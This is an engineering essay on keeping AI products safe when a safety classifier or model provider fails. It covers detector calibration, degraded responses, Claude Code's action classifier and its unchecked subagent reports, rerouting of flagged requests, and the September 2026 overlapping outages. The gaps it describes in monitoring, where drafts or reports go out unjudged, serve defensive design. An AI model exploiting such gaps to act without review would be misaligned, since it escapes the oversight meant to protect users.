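The labeled drafts should come from the product's own traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on a curated collection of prompts, aiming to flag 5% of harmless ones. On prompts from real users, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Thresholds set on one collection of real-user prompts came closer to the target on another, but still didn't match it exactly.

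Calibration can also go out of date when the product changes. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a check on agents' replies was calibrated on 192 harmless replies from each of two models and flagged none of them. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. A team should therefore repeat the test after changing its prompts, its main model or either judge.

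### Small classifiers as a coarse filter

A small classifier on the product's own servers is an attractive backup because it doesn't need an outside provider. Small models can do well on standard tests, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares one favorably with models more than ten times its size. But the report also found that safety datasets and guard models follow inconsistent policies, so a good score on someone else's policy may not carry over to the product's own rules, such as one against revealing unreleased prices.

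Classifiers can also flag harmless text because it contains alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard was right only 77% of the time on a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". Such a model can still work as a coarse filter that blocks the most obvious violations. But unless the team has tested it on every rule the first judge enforces, the product should treat the drafts it lets through as unjudged.

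The classifier can also sort the human queue so that reviewers read the highest-scoring drafts first. Suppose the top 3,600 include 60 of the 125 harmful drafts. Reviewers who miss half would catch 30, compared with about two if they read 3,600 drafts chosen at random. The other 65 harmful drafts would still be among the 121,400 unread ones, so the product would have to keep withholding all the unread drafts until the first judge recovers.

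## Serving a degraded response

When a system withholds a draft, it can still give the user something better than an apology. The safety of this degraded response must not depend on the failed check. To test this, a team can take each rule that the check enforces and ask what else would keep the response from breaking it. Text that a doctor has already approved would pass, for example. A response fails if the team can only answer that the model rarely makes mistakes, because it is then still an unchecked draft.

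Whether a degraded response is safe to serve depends on which check has failed. A list of a customer's recent orders can't contain advice on making weapons, so a shop can show it when the dangerous-advice check is down. The shop shouldn't show it when the check that confirms the customer's identity is down.

### Five common forms

| Response | Does it pass? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Yes | Someone approved it for everyone who might see it |
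| Cached answer | Usually | The check cleared this answer to this question, and it is still true |
| Search results without generated text | Sometimes | The publisher reviewed the pages, and this user may see them |
| Answer from a smaller model | No | Another working check would have to clear it |
| Agent restricted to reading | For its actions | Reading can't send data out, and any text it writes is still a draft |

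Fixed text is the easiest to get right, but the product still has to choose which text to show. If a model picks from 20 approved messages, it may send advice about mild headaches to someone with a head injury. So each message has to be safe for any user who could receive it, or the product has to choose by a simple rule, such as which page the user is on.

The safety check's verdict on a cached answer still applies if the question is the same. "Yes, you can claim that" may be right for one benefit and wrong for another. Some caches match questions by similarity, so a question about appealing against an eviction could return the answer about appealing against a parking fine, and the check would not be working to catch the mistake. Exact matches are safer but rarer. If one question in ten matches exactly, the cache would help 12,500 of the 125,000 users in a three-hour outage. The cache should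 exclude answers that contain account details and answers that were sent while the check was down.

Search results are a good option for a product like GOV.UK Chat, which searches official guidance before its model writes anything. It could show links to the closest pages without the generated answer. The user might get the wrong page, but can see what it is about. On a company's shared drive, the same approach could reveal a list of unreleased prices if the failed check was what kept that list from customers. A machine-written summary above the links would still need a verdict from the safety check.

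A smaller model's answer is new text that nobody has judged, so it isn't necessarily safer just because the model can do less. If its answers are harmful as often as the main model's, 125 harmful answers would go out during the three-hour outage. The number could well be higher, since small models tend to make more mistakes. Answers from another provider's model would also go out unjudged.

### An agent that can still read

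Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, most read-only actions and most file edits inside the project's folder skip the classifier. Nearly everything else goes to it, mainly shell commands and network operations. If Anthropic's server is doing the review and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed".

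When the classifier is down, the agent can still read and edit project files, but it can't take actions that need the classifier's approval, such as deploying software or uploading data. It doesn't enter a special emergency mode. In its guide to Claude Code's error messages, Anthropic advises users whose retries keep failing to continue with read-only tasks and return to the blocked action later.

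Blocking network operations matters even for an agent that only reads. An agent that could read a password file and fetch any web page could send the password to a stranger by including it in the web address it requests. A read-only mode therefore has to treat such requests as sending data.

Claude Code also distinguishes a missing verdict from a block. When another safety check refuses the classifier's request because of earlier content in the conversation, Claude Code denies the action but tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe. Before version 2.1.225, it returned the same message as for a real block. Under server review, it also stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row with no verdict, so the agent doesn't keep retrying indefinitely.

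The handling of subagent reports is an exception that fails the test. A subagent is a helper that the main agent gives part of a job. When it finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives anyway, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The protection then depends partly on a language model following that note. The risk is limited because the subagent's actions had to pass the usual checks and the main agent's later actions will too, but the report is still unchecked.

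### The keyword matcher in KinyaMed

A fallback can run without the failed component and still be unsafe. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a prototype for Rwandan health centres in which a model is meant to read patients' written messages in Kinyarwanda and label them critical, urgent or routine, so that staff see the most serious cases first. Bayizere built the prototype alone. No clinician has validated its labels, and no health centre has used it with patients.

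An earlier build switched to a keyword matcher whenever no model was configured. The matcher didn't need a network either, so it would have kept working through almost any outage. When Bayizere tested it on held-out Kinyarwanda messages, it caught only a small minority of the critical cases and sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message.

Bayizere withholds the exact rates and marks them as not reproducible, because the script that produced them is missing from the project's code. The test messages may also have been less varied than they looked, since the paper's main evaluation set expands nine sentences into 17,942 rows. The result is weak evidence about keyword matching in general but a good reason not to ship this matcher, which Bayizere removed.

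If no model is loaded, or the model can't classify the message or takes too long, the program now returns an error with instructions for staff to triage by hand. It records no symptoms, urgency or place in the queue. This matters because a wrong label does more damage than a missing one. As Bayizere puts it, "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged".

The matcher failed because patients still needed the sound judgment of urgency that the model was there to provide, and the matcher gave a worse one in the same format. Hand triage passes the test because staff can examine the patient and don't rely on the program's judgment.

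Keywords could still be useful if their mistakes could only move a case up the queue. KinyaMed has rules that can force a message to critical but can't lower its urgency, and the database rejects any record in which they have lowered it. The keyword list is empty for now because no clinician has approved one. Cases that the model declines or answers with low confidence rank below critical cases and above urgent ones.

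Raising cases to a higher urgency level also makes it harder to pick out the critical ones. One version of the KinyaMed model passed its safety test by catching 97% of critical messages, but it also marked 7,633 of 7,793 urgent messages as critical. A clinic using it could barely tell the two groups apart. A keyword list long enough to catch every emergency could also mark too many urgent messages as critical.

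The hand-triage message also helps only if the program detects a fault. Bayizere found that the model would load without an error when its tokenizer, which turns words into numbers for the model, was missing. The model then gave well-formed probabilities for text it couldn't process, so nothing triggered the fallback. Bayizere recommends checking at start-up how much of a sample text the tokenizer recognises.

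### Amazon's case against fallback

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallback, for reasons Jacob Gabrielson explains in the Amazon article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. He defines fallback as using a different mechanism to get the same result, rather than retrying or switching to another copy of the same service. His 2019 announcement of the article traces it to a 2006 internal paper, *Modes Considered Harmful*.

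Gabrielson's main complaint is that fallback code rarely runs. A bug in it can go unnoticed for years, and by the time it appears, the engineers may have forgotten how the code works. Testing is of limited help because the failures that trigger a fallback often involve many overloaded machines at once, which is hard to reproduce. The fallback can also fail, or put a sudden load on a system that was working. It must also be worse than the main path in some way, or the team would use it all the time, so Gabrielson questions switching to it when things are already going wrong.

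His example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site around 2001. The site had begun to show shipping speeds beside its products. The database that held the speeds couldn't handle the traffic, so each web server kept a cache and queried the database directly only if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database. The database locked up, and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too.

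A degraded response could cause similar trouble. In the product with a million drafts a day, a search-based fallback for the 1% that time out serves about 7 users a minute, but it would have to serve nearly 700 a minute if the judge went down completely. If the rest of the website uses the same search service, the extra load could take down pages that have nothing to do with AI.

But the shop would have stayed up if the servers had left out the shipping speeds, which would also have been a degraded response, and a much simpler one. Amazon's argument is strongest against fallbacks that try to reproduce the full result, like the keyword matcher or a smaller model. It is much weaker against a fixed message stored in the application, which has little in it that can break.

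If a fallback is essential, Amazon advises using it as often as possible in normal operation. A service can run the main path and the fallback all the time and choose between their results at random, which quickly exposes a fault in either. This would work badly for a chatbot, because half its users would get a list of links instead of an answer. The chatbot could send the list to one user in a thousand, or rely on its daily timeouts to exercise the fallback, but neither would test the fallback at full load.

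A degraded response works better when it reuses something every user already sees. GOV.UK Chat shows links to its source pages with each answer, so a version that dropped the generated text and kept the links would use code that runs on every successful answer. Claude Code's file reading is similar, because the agent reads files routinely whether or not the classifier is available.

Amazon also sends its cloud machines credentials in advance. These stay valid for many hours, so the machines keep working if the delivery system fails. A product can likewise store its cached answers on its own servers, alongside its fixed messages, so that they are still available if the network fails.

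### Degrading because a check fired

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately send some requests to weaker models when a check has worked and flagged the request, so this is not a clear precedent for using a smaller model in an outage.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI began sending some requests to a less capable model. GPT-5.3-Codex, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field. Anthropic sorts requests to its Opus models by type, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, according to *Redeploying Fable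 5*.

| Model the user chose | What the check flagged | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 answers |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber misuse | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Higher-risk offensive cyber work | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology that could also do harm | Opus 5 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Some work on building advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
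| Claude Opus 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

A weaker model makes sense here because the danger comes from what the stronger one can do. If a model can't write a working exploit, mistakenly letting the request through matters less. Opus 4.8 also has its own safety checks, so it may refuse the request.

When the check is down, the product has no flag or category to identify which requests should go to the weaker model, so it would have to send all of them or none. Sending all of them could be acceptable if the check's only job was to keep a strong model's hacking skills from attackers, provided the weaker model lacks those skills. It wouldn't help enforce a rule against revealing a customer's address, which a weak model can break as easily as a strong one.

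Neither Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for programmers, nor OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* covers what happens when the classifier itself fails to return a decision. In Anthropic's guide, only a classifier's decision to decline a request triggers the switch to another model. If the requested model is overloaded or has a server error, the programmer gets the error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the original refusal stands. When the classifier fails, the request might end in a server error or go through unscreened, and a customer who needs to know which would have to ask the provider.

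Both companies are clearer about actions. Claude Code denies an action when its classifier gives no decision. OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed tool call and to "fail closed when review is unavailable".

### Telling users they got less

In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice when the model changes, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model. The checks read files and search results as well as the user's messages, so a document the user hadn't opened could trigger a switch, and without the notice they might not realize they were getting a weaker answer.

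When OpenAI published *Cyber Safety*, only the latest test version of its command-line tool showed a message about rerouting. OpenAI expected to add the message to its other apps within days. Programmers could find the name of the responding model in their request logs.

Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which applied to requests about building advanced language models. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide published on June 9, listed three areas in which checks blocked requests to the model, but this wasn't among them. A researcher comparing models that week could have recorded a weakened answer as Fable 5's best. On June 11, WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised, saying "We made the wrong trade-off", and would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's current help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 describes the checks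 as "intended to visibly fall back".

A company that builds on Anthropic's models has to tell its own users when a weaker model has taken over. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. But after a switch, Anthropic may send later turns straight to the weaker model for about an hour, and those responses have no marker. A program that checks only for the marker would notify the user about the first weaker answer but not the later ones, so it should check the model's name in every response.

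A product that serves a degraded response because its safety check failed should be open about it. It can show the date on a cached answer, or introduce search results with a note such as "We can't show a written answer right now. These official pages may help." The user then knows that something is missing and can come back later or ask someone else.

However, labeling an unchecked answer doesn't make it safe. A product that shows a smaller model's answer under the words "not checked" has still failed open, and someone who has just swallowed a packet of painkillers may read the answer and miss the label.

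## Outages that hit several AI providers at once

Switching to a second provider works only if that provider is still up. On the morning of September 3, 2026, outages hit OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). None of the companies has linked its outage to the others.

### The morning of September 3

The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California.

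| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok goes down |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, begin to fail |
| 15:25 | Anthropic says only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have raised error rates |
| 15:49 | OpenAI has applied a fix, and its services are recovering |
| 16:16 | Claude's outage ends |
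| 17:07 | Grok's outage ends |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok. Claude's later times come from Anthropic's status page, as copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives OpenAI's start time, and Schoon's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026) gives OpenAI's progress at 15:49.

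Other reports give different times. CircleID calls Grok's outage the earliest confirmed failure, although its own times put Claude's seven minutes earlier. ITPro first says that all three companies reported trouble from about 13:30, then gives a timeline in which OpenAI's began more than an hour later. Rigsby's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* puts the start of OpenAI's outage at 14:58, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports user complaints from around 14:30. OpenAI declared the problem resolved at 16:15 according to ITPro, or 16:55 according to Engadget.

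Some of this disagreement is normal, because companies usually notice a fault some minutes after it starts and often keep an incident open after the repair to see whether it holds. A seven-minute gap between two status pages is therefore too small to show which service failed first.

The length of the overlap depends on the same choices. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes. That matches the time from 14:43 to 16:16, so Ticong appears to have counted ChatGPT as failing until Claude recovered. If OpenAI's fix worked as soon as the company applied it, the overlap was at most 66 minutes. Anthropic posted at the time that Claude Fable 5.1 had recovered by 15:25, which would make the overlap at most 42 minutes for people using that model.

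Products that call models through a provider's API, the interface for programs, rather than its chatbot may have had a working fallback. Claude's API and Grok's API both failed, but OpenAI's notices, as Engadget and CircleID report them, name only ChatGPT and Codex. If OpenAI's API kept working, a product that switched from Claude to an OpenAI model would have stayed up. The API's absence from the notices doesn't prove that it worked, but a team that used it that morning could check its own logs.

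Claude's outage was also partial. At 13:50 Anthropic posted what it called an exhaustive list of affected models: Mythos 5 and 5.1, Fable 5 and 5.1, and Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5. Claude Sonnet 5 wasn't on the list, but it had a separate 22-minute incident that day, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). A product that drafted with Opus 5 and judged the drafts with Sonnet 5 could have lost the two models at different times, even though both come from Anthropic.

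### What the companies said about the causes

SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation, blaming "an outage at our Memphis compute center". It apologized to its "impacted compute partners", meaning other companies that use its computers, but didn't name them or say what had gone wrong in Memphis. Elon Musk said the company was taking corrective action, Engadget reported.

Anthropic told reporters that "an infrastructure issue caused a partial outage", according to Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*. Fifteen minutes after its first notice, the company had posted that it knew the cause, but it did not say what it was in its posts or its statement. An infrastructure issue could be a power failure in a rented building or a bad setting in Anthropic's own software.

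OpenAI said a routing error made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users. Routing directs each request to a machine that can answer it, so a routing error can stop a service even when its models are running normally.

People quickly suspected a cloud or network company that all three might use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were "operating normally". Status pages are weak evidence in the first hour of an outage. In June 2025, for example, Google's Service Control failure also took down its status page. The pages are more reliable a day later, because by then many other customers would have complained about a large cloud failure. CircleID points out that the three companies could still share a smaller supplier whose faults don't appear on any of these pages.

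Some outlets counted Google's Gemini as a fourth outage. The evidence is a rise in user complaints, which Schoon saw falling again by 15:49. Google issued no outage notice, as Walker (2026) noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway*, and its Cloud Service Health history has no matching Gemini event. Gemini may have slowed down for some people, but users also tend to report trouble just after reading that other chatbots are down, so Gemini doesn't belong in the count of confirmed outages.

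The companies could clear up most of this by publishing post-mortems, detailed reports of what failed and why. Anthropic has published one before, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which explained three infrastructure bugs that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse. None of the three companies is known to have published one for September 3.

### The Memphis lease

Many people suspected that Claude failed because Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX in Memphis. The two companies announced the deal on May 6, 2026. It provides more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). It covers all of a data center called Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion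 a month in rent, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

The case for a shared cause is fairly strong. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI said the Memphis failure had also affected other companies, and Anthropic is its best-known computing customer there. Anthropic recovered 51 minutes earlier, which would make sense if it had moved some of its work to computers elsewhere.

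But the lease also gives a reason to doubt this theory, because if Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs somewhere else. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in a directory of large data centers, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as the user. According to Bloomberg, SpaceX rented the building out after running into delays and mismatched chips while trying to connect it to its other data centers. So the "Memphis compute center" that took Grok down may be a different building from the one Anthropic rents.

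A single fault could still have affected both buildings through something they share, such as a power supply or a network link. Finding out whether this happened would require SpaceXAI to say which building failed or Anthropic to say where its fault was.

Anthropic also gets computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, so losing one site needn't stop Claude everywhere. Some models failed while others kept working, which would fit equally well with the loss of a site that mainly served the failed models or a faulty software update to them. A common cause for the Claude and Grok outages is the most likely explanation on this evidence, but a team shouldn't record it as fact in its risk register.

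### Did people leaving Claude overload ChatGPT?

ChatGPT began to fail 73 minutes after Grok. ITPro reported that some users on X suggested people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* raised a similar possibility and named automatic retries as another possible cause, but said the outages may have been unrelated.

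One provider's outage could plausibly overload another. Suppose two providers each have capacity for 100 requests a second and normally receive 80. If one goes down and 30% of its traffic moves to the other, the second provider receives 104 and starts to fail too. Products with automatic switching would redirect all their traffic within seconds, faster than people would switch. Retries could then keep the second provider down, just as they can keep a single judge down.

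There is no verified evidence that this happened on September 3. OpenAI gave a different cause, and nobody has published figures showing a surge in its traffic before 14:43. The delay counts slightly against the theory, because most people who wanted another chatbot would have tried one within minutes, but it doesn't rule the theory out, since the American working day was getting busier through that hour. Overload can also lead to a routing error, for example if engineers make a mistake while redirecting traffic away from a crowded data center.

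IsDown's summary of Claude's outage, which the site labels as AI-generated, says that users received "529 Overloaded" errors, a phrase that doesn't appear in Anthropic's posts on the same page. Even if the summary is accurate, the errors don't necessarily mean that Claude had more users than usual, because a service can also become overloaded by losing capacity. For example, a service that can handle 100 requests a second and usually receives 80 would be overloaded if it lost half its machines.

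The closest thing to evidence of such a domino effect is from June 4, 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity went down together. According to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*, ChatGPT was unavailable from 7:33 to 10:17 a.m. Pacific time, and Claude was back by 9:10. Perplexity showed a message attributing its trouble to a surge in requests, which would be consistent with ChatGPT's users switching to it. But the message doesn't show where the requests came from, and a programmer may have written it in advance for any failure. Claude's error was that part of its website hadn't loaded, which could have had a different cause. None of the companies had explained the outages when the article appeared.

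### Services that several providers share

Some joint failures have a known cause. On October 20, 2025, AWS had a fault in the DNS for DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's customers use. DNS turns a name into a machine's network address, so when it fails, programs can't find the database even if it is working. Nine days later, Microsoft had an incident in Azure Front Door, a service that carries web traffic to its customers' applications.

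Ookla, which owns the complaint-tracking site Downdetector, counted more than 315,000 reports in the United States for the AWS outage and nearly 96,000 for the Azure one. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), which summarizes the company's study, presents both as examples of cloud failures that can spread to AI services. The counts measure user complaints and don't show which AI products stopped working or for how long.

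A Cloudflare outage can also affect many websites at once, because the company's network sits between them and their visitors. The outage on December 5, 2025, took down Claude.ai, and during the one on November 18, visitors to other companies' sites saw error pages. Such an outage can make a model unreachable even if the model itself still works. A chatbot's website and its API can use different network services, so one may go down while the other works.

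Two providers can therefore have separate models, staff and data centers and still fail together. Ookla's study divides an AI service into layers: the app people see, the provider's systems for tasks such as login and routing, the cloud company's computers and databases, and the network services that connect users to all of it. A team that compares two providers by their models is mostly looking at the parts they are least likely to share.

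The dependency can also lie outside the model provider. On Friday, November 13, 2026, a worldwide failure of Microsoft 365 disrupted Outlook and Teams. Anthropic confirmed that it also broke the connector that lets Claude search a user's Microsoft mail and calendar. Switching to another provider presumably wouldn't have helped, because its model would have needed the same mailbox. Similarly, if a safety check's judge has to look up a customer's permissions in a company's Microsoft files before clearing a draft, it can't give a verdict while those files are unreachable, even if its own model is running well.

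Claude had two outages of its own that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. The first, which Anthropic reported at 9:58 UTC and declared resolved at 11:58, stopped people from logging in to Claude.ai and Claude Code. The second ran from 13:09 to 15:38 and also affected the API. Anthropic hasn't attributed either one to Microsoft. The confirmed link to Microsoft covers the connector and the version of Claude that works inside Outlook.

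LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) reported another joint outage on April 20, 2026, but its cause remains unconfirmed.

| How services fail together | Cases with a confirmed cause | Suspected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computers | Grok and unnamed SpaceXAI customers, September 3, 2026 | Claude, the same day |
| Shared cloud or network service | AWS, October 20, 2025; Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | An unknown supplier, September 3, 2026 |
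| Shared software | Microsoft 365 and Claude's connector, November 13, 2026 | Claude's other outages that day |
| Users moving to a rival | None | Perplexity, June 4, 2024; ChatGPT, September 3, 2026 |
| Coincidence | None | ChatGPT, September 3, 2026 |

Coincidence is hard to confirm because it requires showing that each outage had a separate cause. OpenAI's routing error is the closest to a known, separate cause. If it was unrelated to the extra traffic and to Memphis, ChatGPT failed at the same time as the others by chance.

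### How often providers are down

Whether that is believable depends on how often each service fails. Ookla's study covers 3.7 million complaints from American users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, AWS and Azure over the 471 days up to April 16, 2026. It counts a day as a serious disruption for a service if complaints exceeded ten times that service's daily median.

| Service | Serious disruption days, January to March 2026 |
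|---|---|
| Claude | 39 |
| Gemini | 7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 2 |

The total was 51, compared with six in the same months of 2025. A day counts in full whether the trouble lasted ten minutes or ten hours, and a complaint about a slow reply counts as much as one about a service that is down. The count therefore does not show that Claude was down for 39 of 90 days.

The threshold also makes services with steady popularity look more reliable. Claude averaged 2,830 complaints a day in March, three times its February figure, and IEEE ComSoc links its disruptions to rapid growth. If Ookla took the median over the whole study, a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily by the end, even if each user had no more trouble than before. ChatGPT starts from a larger base of complaints, so a fault has to prompt far more complaints before that day passes the threshold.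 Ookla called Claude "the clearest example of scale-up volatility", which seems right, but the ratio of 39 to 2 probably exaggerates the difference in reliability.

The figures also don't measure joint failures. The total rises by two whether Claude and Gemini both have outages on Tuesday or Claude has one on Tuesday and Gemini has one on Friday.

Status pages give incident lengths in hours. The six incidents below each affected several Claude models in the summer of 2026, and there may have been more. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #5238* (2026), *Incident #6018*, *Incident #6173*, *Incident #6633* and *Incident #6939* are copies of Anthropic's posts. The length of the August 3 incident comes from IsDown's *Error rates across multiple models* (2026).

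| Date | Time from first post to last | Period of errors, where Anthropic gave it |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | 3 h 4 min | 1 h 55 min |
| July 29 | 2 h 46 min | |
| August 3 | about 1 h 24 min | |
| August 4 | 1 h 11 min | |
| August 24 | 3 h 24 min | 2 h 46 min |
| September 3 | 2 h 57 min | |

Together these incidents lasted just under 15 hours in 58 days, or 1.1% of the time, so Claude was free of such incidents for at most 98.9% of the period. Anthropic was reporting raised error rates, and many requests still succeeded, so 98.9% is not a measure of availability. If traffic was even and half of requests failed during each incident, a product would have lost about 0.5% of its calls over the summer, which happens to match the 99.5% availability in the earlier examples. If a tenth failed, it would have lost 0.1%.

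The posting times also overstate how long the errors lasted. On July 8, the incident stayed open over an hour longer than the errors did. The posts are also of little help in working out what two providers have in common. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026), on a May 6 incident, consists of four short posts over 82 minutes and gives no cause.

Even rough figures like these help in judging whether the September 3 outages coincided by chance. Claude had at least five multi-model incidents in the eight weeks before that date. At that rate, the chance that one would begin within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is about 1 in 1,200. If Claude had an incident every other day, the chance would still be only 1 in 200.

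This overstates the case somewhat, because people pick out striking days after the fact. If five large providers each have about 30 incidents a year at random times, incidents at two different providers will start within seven minutes of each other roughly once every four years. Outages probably cluster in American working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, which would make such coincidences more common. Chance could therefore explain the Claude and Grok outages, but a shared fault in Memphis is a stronger explanation, since SpaceXAI has confirmed that other customers there had trouble.

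ChatGPT's outage is much easier to explain. Rigsby reported that it was the service's second that week, after one on Monday. If ChatGPT has an outage every week and Claude has an open incident 1% of the time, ChatGPT will go down during a Claude incident about once every two years by chance. Once Claude and Grok were both failing, for whatever reason, it took only one ordinary coincidence for all three to be down that morning.

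## How shared failures change the fallback design

Two providers that each fail occasionally will sometimes be down at the same time by chance. Shared faults, even rare ones, usually cause far more joint downtime than chance does. A team that plans to rely on a second provider therefore needs to know roughly how much the two have in common.

### The beta-factor model

The nuclear industry has worked on this problem since the 1970s. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and engineers in many industries now use it, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause also disables the other components. The share with a common cause is β (beta). If β is 10%, one in ten of a component's failures has a cause that disables all the others too.

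If two providers are each down for a fraction q of the time, both are down for a fraction of roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The term βq covers shared faults, and the squared term covers separate faults that happen to overlap. Suppose each provider is down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or 13 minutes. If β is 10%, shared faults take both down for 0.05% of the year, or 4.4 hours, and overlapping separate faults bring the total to about 4.6 hours.

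| β | Time a year when both providers are down |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 30% | 13 hours |
| 80% | 35 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

Even at a β of 1%, shared faults cause two-thirds of the joint downtime. At 10%, a second provider is still well worth having, because it cuts the time with no working provider from 44 hours to under five. But that is still about 20 times as long as the 13 minutes a team might have promised its managers.

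Shared outages limit the benefit of more reliable providers. If both providers halved their downtime, chance overlaps between their outages would fall by three-quarters, but shared outages would fall only by half.

### How far to trust the figure

The biggest weakness is the 10% used for β above, which is an assumption because β has no established value for AI providers. Outage records from many services could provide a better estimate. Researchers have begun to study such outages in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (2025), which *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) cites.

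Industrial values of β are only a loose guide. IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment, has a 37-question checklist that gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for control logic and between 1% and 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 gives values from about 0.1% for a design with the best scores to 30% for one with the worst. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the IEC checklist's scores seem arbitrary and that many of its questions are hard to answer, even for the equipment's designers.

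A team could estimate β from its own logs, but it would have very few outages to count. Suppose a provider had six outages over a summer and one overlapped, possibly by coincidence, with an outage at the backup. The estimate would be one in six, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 64%. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time, that interval corresponds to between 24 minutes and 28 hours of joint downtime a year.

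β is the fraction of failures that are shared, but the formula above applies it to hours of downtime. If shared outages last longer than ordinary ones, as the loss of a whole data center might, the formula will underestimate the hours of shared downtime.

The model also assumes that a shared fault disables every component. With β at 10%, adding a third provider would cut downtime by only 11 minutes a year, because the 4.4 hours of shared faults would take down all three. This assumption is probably too pessimistic. A fault in one data center might affect two companies that use it while a third keeps running, as may have happened on September 3, 2026.

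In other cases the model underestimates the risk. Smith and Watson's widely used 1980 definition of common cause failure excludes cascades, in which one component's failure brings down the next. If customers leaving one provider overload another, the product can be left with no working provider, but β doesn't cover that failure.

Fleming's model applies to identical components. When components differ, engineers use the geometric mean of their failure rates, which works only if the rates are similar. If one provider is down 2% of the time and the other 0.02%, the geometric mean is 0.2%. With a β of 10%, the shared downtime would be 0.02%, which equals the better provider's total downtime and would mean that all of its outages were shared.

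I would use the model to compare designs and to see which assumptions matter, and would not put its output in a contract.

### Hosting the judge with the model

The same arithmetic applies to a model and the judge that checks its drafts. A joint failure is easier to handle than a failure of the judge alone, because it leaves no draft to check.

The table again uses an assumed downtime of 0.5% each for the model and the judge. It compares two independent providers with a single provider where 80% of failures affect both.

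| State | Two independent providers | One provider, β of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Model up, judge down | 44 hours a year | 9 hours a year |
| Model down, judge up | 44 hours | 9 hours |
| Both down | 13 minutes | 35 hours |

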